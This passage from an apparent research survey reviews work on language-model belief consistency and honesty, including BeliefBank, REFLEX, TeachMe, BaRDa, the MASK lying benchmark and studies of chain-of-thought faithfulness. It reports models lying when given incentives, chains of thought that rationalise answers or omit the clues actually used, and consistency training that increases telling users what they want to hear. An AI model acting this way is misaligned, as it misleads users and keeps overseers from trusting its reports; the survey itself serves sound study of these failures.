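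Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to generate a necessary rule. For example, the system answered that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, rather than the liver, because it had not generated the rule that people can live with one lung. About another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, either because the model assigned them high confidence or because it had little evidence against them. Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers each accounted for about 10%. One bad rule led from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" to the conclusion that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

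### Why accuracy rose in BeliefBank but not in REFLEX

Neither paper tests this question, so any answer is an inference from their designs. The most likely reason is that BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge. A rule that plants are not vertebrates can remove a false belief that the model's other answers would not contradict. In REFLEX, the beliefs and inferences come from the same model, and the general constraints contain no facts about plants or ice. REFLEX can use one belief to correct another, but it has little information that could correct a confident mistake. ConCoRD fits this explanation, since its links come from a second model.

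The way Kassner and colleagues labeled BeliefBank's facts probably increased the gain. They marked some facts true or false by hand, then inferred the other labels from the rules. The solver enforces the same rules, so it pushes Macaw's answers toward labels that those rules helped produce.

Outside knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random context raised F1 without using any rules. The tests also differ. Macaw's main fault was saying "yes" too often, and every wrong "yes" counts as an error in BeliefBank's test. In a multiple-choice test, a model that accepts every option can still be right if it is most confident in the correct one, so REFLEX may have had fewer easy mistakes to fix.

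### TeachMe: corrections from a user

A user can also supply the missing knowledge directly. BeliefBank briefly tested this by having a person correct an average of six bad beliefs after the first batch of questions. The final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points, on top of the direct gain from the corrections.

Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark built TeachMe around such corrections (*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, 2022). It shows the user an answer with Entailer's premises, and the user can reject a premise or add a missing fact. TeachMe stores the correction as a sentence. For each later question, it retrieves up to five stored sentences with similar wording, gives them to the model as context and makes the model try a separate proof starting from each one.

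In one exchange, TeachMe answered that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe's next argument relied on another false belief, that magnets attract copper, which the user also rejected. When the user later asked about a copper pan, the system retrieved the correction and answered correctly.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first used a simulated user, which supplied the key science fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, about 30% of the time. TeachMe's accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Both results were within about one percentage point of its accuracy when given the key facts for all the training questions.

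Some of TeachMe's improvement was luck. In a sample of 50 answers that changed from wrong to right, 24% relied on an incoherent proof built from an irrelevant fact. Among 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong, the most common problem (54%) was failing to retrieve the right fact even though it was in memory.

Eight people from the institute then each taught TeachMe using five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen topics that were difficult for TeachMe, and the test questions relied on the same five science facts as the teaching questions. The experiment therefore shows that corrections carry over to closely related questions, but provides little evidence about more distant ones.

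Stored facts can also cause errors. In one case, an irrelevant fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns changed the scores just enough for TeachMe to conclude that penguins breathe through gills. Facts may contradict each other as the memory grows, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest repairing these conflicts with methods like BeliefBank's.

### Training a model to be consistent

Solvers and memories add work to every question. Calanzone and colleagues instead trained the model itself to follow rules. A rule "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. If a and b are the model's probabilities for the two statements, and the method treats them as independent, then

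P(rule holds) = 1 − a(1 − b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the probability that the rule holds is 0.46. Raising b to 0.9 increases it to 0.91. Training minimizes −log P(rule holds), which pushes the model's probabilities toward agreement. Lowering a would also raise P(rule holds), so one version of the method ties A to its known truth value.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on facts about seven entities and tested it on the 85 entities in BeliefBank. Its F1 rose from 81 to 96 and its consistency from 83% to 99%, while ConCoRD scored 91 on both. The trained model took about a third less time than ConCoRD to answer the test questions. They suspect it generalized so well because the training and test facts were similar.

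A model can learn one kind of consistency without the others, so a consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers. After training on implications alone, Meta's Llama 2 7B satisfied 99% of the implications that applied and had an F1 of 98. But its consistency on negations was only 1%, meaning it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Training on both implications and negations raised its negation consistency to 82% but lowered its F1 to 75.

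### Consistency in recent models

Recent models still contradict themselves, particularly over negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked logic questions in several equivalent forms. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the 350 groups of questions, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on about 60%. GPT-5.4 did worst on nested negations, at 50%. Changing the prompting technique made no significant difference.

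Whether larger models are more consistent depends on how researchers measure consistency. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues examined which words models treated as plausible continuations. They found the opposite trend for some rules in models that had only undergone pretraining. On implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the share of examples on which Google's Gemma 3 models beat chance fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. On negation, none of the 12 models tested beat chance on more than about 23% of examples.

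The decline on implications probably reflects word choice more than belief. Larger models tended to give the specific word ("dog") a higher probability than the general one ("mammal"), which breaks the rule under this measure. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their test also doesn't have the models judge whether a statement is true, so it doesn't measure belief in the Ai2 group's sense.

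*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) examines how models revise degrees of belief and whether they combine the same evidence consistently. The average discrepancy was 0.26 decibels for GPT-5.6-sol, 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for a Qwen3 model answering without extended reasoning. Further training made the Qwen3 model more consistent, but the version with the most accurate forecasts was not the most consistent.

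Chen, Jörke and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, likewise found that models often performed better when their updates departed from Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given evidence. They conclude that the models' underlying picture of the world is wrong, so reasoning perfectly from it doesn't give the best results.

Memory may matter as much as reasoning ability for consistency. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models state in separate conversations often break the rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. BeliefBank was an early attempt to carry beliefs from one question to the next by storing a model's answers. REFLEX builds a new belief graph for every question and leaves a persistent one for future work.

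## Truthfulness, honesty and the effect of larger models

A system with consistent beliefs can still be wrong or say things it doesn't believe. In later work, the Ai2 group tried to measure these two problems separately, using terms from a 2021 paper on AI and lying. By then, much larger models were answering the same questions more accurately than the group's own systems.

### Two different standards

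Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. They call it undeluded if what it believes is true. For every statement S:

- truthful: states(S) → true(S)
- honest: states(S) → believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) → true(S)

A system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful. Honesty alone doesn't ensure truthfulness, because a system that believes swallows have gills and says so is honest but wrong. A system that has no beliefs and says nothing is truthful, honest and undeluded, so developers also need systems to be informative.

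The Entailer paper had used "truthful" differently, to describe reasoning whose statements the model itself accepts. If the model had accepted that animals have six legs, its argument about the rabbit would have counted as truthful in this sense. Evans and colleagues would call that property something closer to "honest".

Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, mainly because it is easier to check than honesty. Anyone can compare a statement with the facts, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie might deliberately build one that is hard to interpret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

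Enforcing honesty could also backfire. If training rewards a system for making a false statement but penalizes it for contradicting its beliefs, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, an outcome Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". This incentive did not apply to Entailer, because its developers froze the model before using self-querying to filter its premises.

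*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that rewarding true answers doesn't guarantee honesty either. For example, a model that believes whales are fish might learn to answer "mammal" for the reward without changing its belief. Honesty and truthfulness coincide only under certain conditions. The paper shows that honest agents are also truthful if they are sufficiently capable and know enough about their environment.

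### BaRDa: separating facts from reasoning

Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) adopted Evans and colleagues' definitions of truthfulness and honesty in *BaRDa*. They measured truthfulness by factual accuracy, and honesty by whether a system reports the correct implications of its beliefs. For example, a system that says birds can fly should also say that sparrows can. Reporting such implications was part of the richer standard of belief in the group's earlier papers.

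Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes, paid for part of the work on Entailer and REFLEX. The BaRDa paper thanks it for "inspiring and providing funding for this research". The papers, however, mostly present the work as a way to make answers easier to understand and trust.

BaRDa contains 3,000 inferences built from 6,681 true and 2,319 false statements. It crosses true and false facts with valid and invalid steps, as in these examples about armor:

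- **True facts, valid step:** armor is made of metal and metal conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity.
- **True facts, invalid step:** armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity.
- **False facts, valid step:** armor is made of wood and wood conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity.
- **False facts, invalid step:** armor is made of wood and wood conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity.

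The group had noticed that models tend to accept an inference when all its statements are true, which is known as belief bias. The mixed cases in the test, which pair true facts with invalid steps or false facts with valid ones, prevent a model from getting every answer right by checking the facts and ignoring the reasoning.

Clark and colleagues took 500 inferences from EntailmentBank and generated the rest with Entailer and GPT-3. Three crowdworkers judged each generated statement and inference, and the researchers favored items on which the workers agreed. They then tested four OpenAI models, with these results in percent:

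| Measure | GPT-3 curie | GPT-3 davinci | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual accuracy | 74.1 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning accuracy, all steps | 63.1 | 78.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| True facts, valid step | 96.3 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| True facts, invalid step | 10.4 | 34.0 | 31.1 | 42.1 |
| False facts, valid step | 96.2 | 83.4 | 58.1 | 75.2 |
| False facts, invalid step | 17.4 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
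| Consistency | 98.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

GPT-4 rejected 90.0% of the invalid steps that involved a false statement, but only 42.1% of those in which every statement was true. Its reasoning accuracy was about 60% on the mixed cases and would have been about 91% without them, so a test that left them out could have overstated the model's ability to judge an argument. These scores are from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models.

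GPT-3 curie, the smallest model, had the highest consistency, probably because it accepted almost everything. It accepted the premises and the inference in 2,649 of the 3,000 cases, and the conclusion as well in 2,598 of those. Only 1,178 cases had true facts and a valid inference. For example, it accepted the inference that galaxies have stars because galaxies and stars are both celestial bodies.

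Some of the errors come from incorrect labels. For example, BaRDa labels "soil does not contain energy" as true, so GPT-4's disagreement counts as a mistake. The dataset also covers only simple statements, mostly about science, and one kind of everyday inference.

### Does BaRDa measure honesty?

BaRDa separates knowledge from reasoning well, but its link to honesty is weak. Reasoning accuracy compares a model's judgments with human labels, so it measures competence rather than honesty. People can be honest but bad at logic, and lying well requires some skill at it. When GPT-4 accepted an invalid step, it misjudged the argument, but that isn't evidence that it was hiding a belief.

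The consistency score comes closer, since it compares a model's answers with one another. But if a model believes whatever it says "yes" to, its answer to a yes/no question can never contradict its belief, so it cannot lie. Suppose a model falsely tells customers that a helmet passed a safety test, despite having information that it did not. If the model also says that helmets that pass the test are safe and that this helmet is safe, its answers are consistent.

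To detect a lie, researchers need separate measures of what a model states and what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get both by asking about the same fact under different conditions. In one prompt, they give the model a reason to make a false statement, for example in a press release. They also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes/no facts they ask two more questions about related details.

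If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and they measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that evades the question or has no consistent belief doesn't count as lying.

The study tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may partly explain the honesty result, because smaller models less often have consistent beliefs to contradict.

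Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that many of the false statements were not simple errors. It is less clear whether all of them were lies, because the researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. The benchmark would also count a model as honest if it gave the same false answer under pressure and in neutral questioning. Still, it is a much better test of honesty than BaRDa, because it can detect at least some lies.

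Neither benchmark tests whether a model admits what it doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) treats such admissions as part of "epistemic honesty", making claims only as strongly as the evidence justifies. By this standard, a model that states a lucky guess with confidence is accurate but not honest.

### What larger models changed

Entailer and REFLEX both used a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models such as ChatGPT, but had not tested this. They suggested replacing Entailer's specially trained functions with prompts. A model could be asked to explain a statement in two steps, then asked separately whether it accepts each step.

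Larger models had already overtaken Entailer on accuracy. Entailer scored 75.2% on OBQA, and Tafjord and colleagues note that GPT-3 had earlier scored 57.6% without examples and 65.4% with a few. By 2022, other researchers had reached 88.4% with GPT-3 and 91.0% with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, by giving the models worked examples and combining several of their written rationales. This extra help makes the comparison uneven, but Entailer's main advantage was now its explanations.

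The larger models reasoned through a chain of thought, which is text a model writes before its answer. This method works on many kinds of problems and needs no separate program to search for proofs, but it lacks Entailer's guarantee that the system chose its answer by the stated reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) explains that reasoning written before an answer need not have caused it. One of its tests cuts the chain short and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer rarely changes, the rest of the chain probably had little effect.

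*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, by this kind of measure, the 13-billion-parameter model in one family depended on its chain more than the smaller and larger versions did. The dependence probably declines at larger sizes because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out any steps. Its chain then has less influence on the answer, even if every step is correct.

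### Are the chains of reasoning models faithful?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, are better in some respects. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 leading models and one pretrained model on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right much more often on one question than the other and its errors followed a general bias toward "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

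GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly argued that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The model may have chosen "no" first and then generated a reason to support it, although a change of wording can also affect which facts a model recalls. BeliefBank could catch such a contradiction, given a rule that links the two answers. Entailer might miss it, because it handles each question separately and could find a convincing proof for each answer.

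Chains of thought are much more informative when a model needs them. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues were obvious, while others took several steps to work out.

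METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed its chain of thought to understand the clue. In three of these runs, the chain plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Another model, which saw the chain but not the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time across all clues, including easy ones. It wrongly reported clue use in 3.8% of runs without a clue. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

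A chain of thought can thus reveal what a model is doing without describing it fully. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly warn that a chain's omission of a hint does not by itself prove the chain unfaithful.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when a model settles on its answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity while it was still writing its chain of thought. They also had a second model read the chain of thought and try to tell which answer the first had reached. They then compared how quickly the probes and the second model became accurate. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the internal activity does.

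For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in its answer had been above 90% from the start.

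These probes avoid one problem with the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann criticized, because their training labels are the model's own answers and don't depend on people knowing what is true. But they show only that the answer was readable early, and the model could still have used the later text to check it.

Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probes could read the largest model's answer earlier than the smaller models' answers. The smaller models' chains matched their internal activity more closely at first, probably because these models needed the reasoning more. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that training method predicted these rates better than size did.

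Problem difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A model has to use its chain of thought to solve hard problems, so the text usually contains the important steps, but on easy problems it can write a convincing chain that has little effect on its answer.

### Self-querying and belief graphs with current models

Published tests of REFLEX-style belief graphs on current models are hard to find. Some recent work uses parts of the approach for other purposes. The neutral questions in MASK are a form of self-querying, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) judges an answer's credibility by whether the model maintains it in different contexts.

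The most similar recent work may be *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), which is about translating mathematical statements into a formal language. It asks a language model which candidate translations imply which others, and uses the answers to build a graph. In one experiment, the researchers removed the graph and had the same model judge each candidate separately. The model then rejected every candidate for 12 statements and contradicted the order of implication for 8. The version with the graph did neither, which is good evidence that linking judgments can help even newer models.

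However, it has the same weakness as Entailer because one model fills every role. The researchers asked the model about each link five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 86% of the links. They caution that this agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) also represents a model's answers as a graph and looks for loops in it. If a model's answers put A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one must be wrong. The method detects and repairs contradictions about order, but does not build an explanation from the model's beliefs.

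Other researchers want to train consistency into the model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score related answers together as well as one at a time. One version of their proposal maximizes

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency,

where a group of answers scores 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. The same formula can cover contradictions between facts, answers that change to please the user, and explanations that don't match a model's behavior. The ordinary objective has to remain because a model could otherwise be consistent in trivial ways, such as by giving every question the same answer. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.
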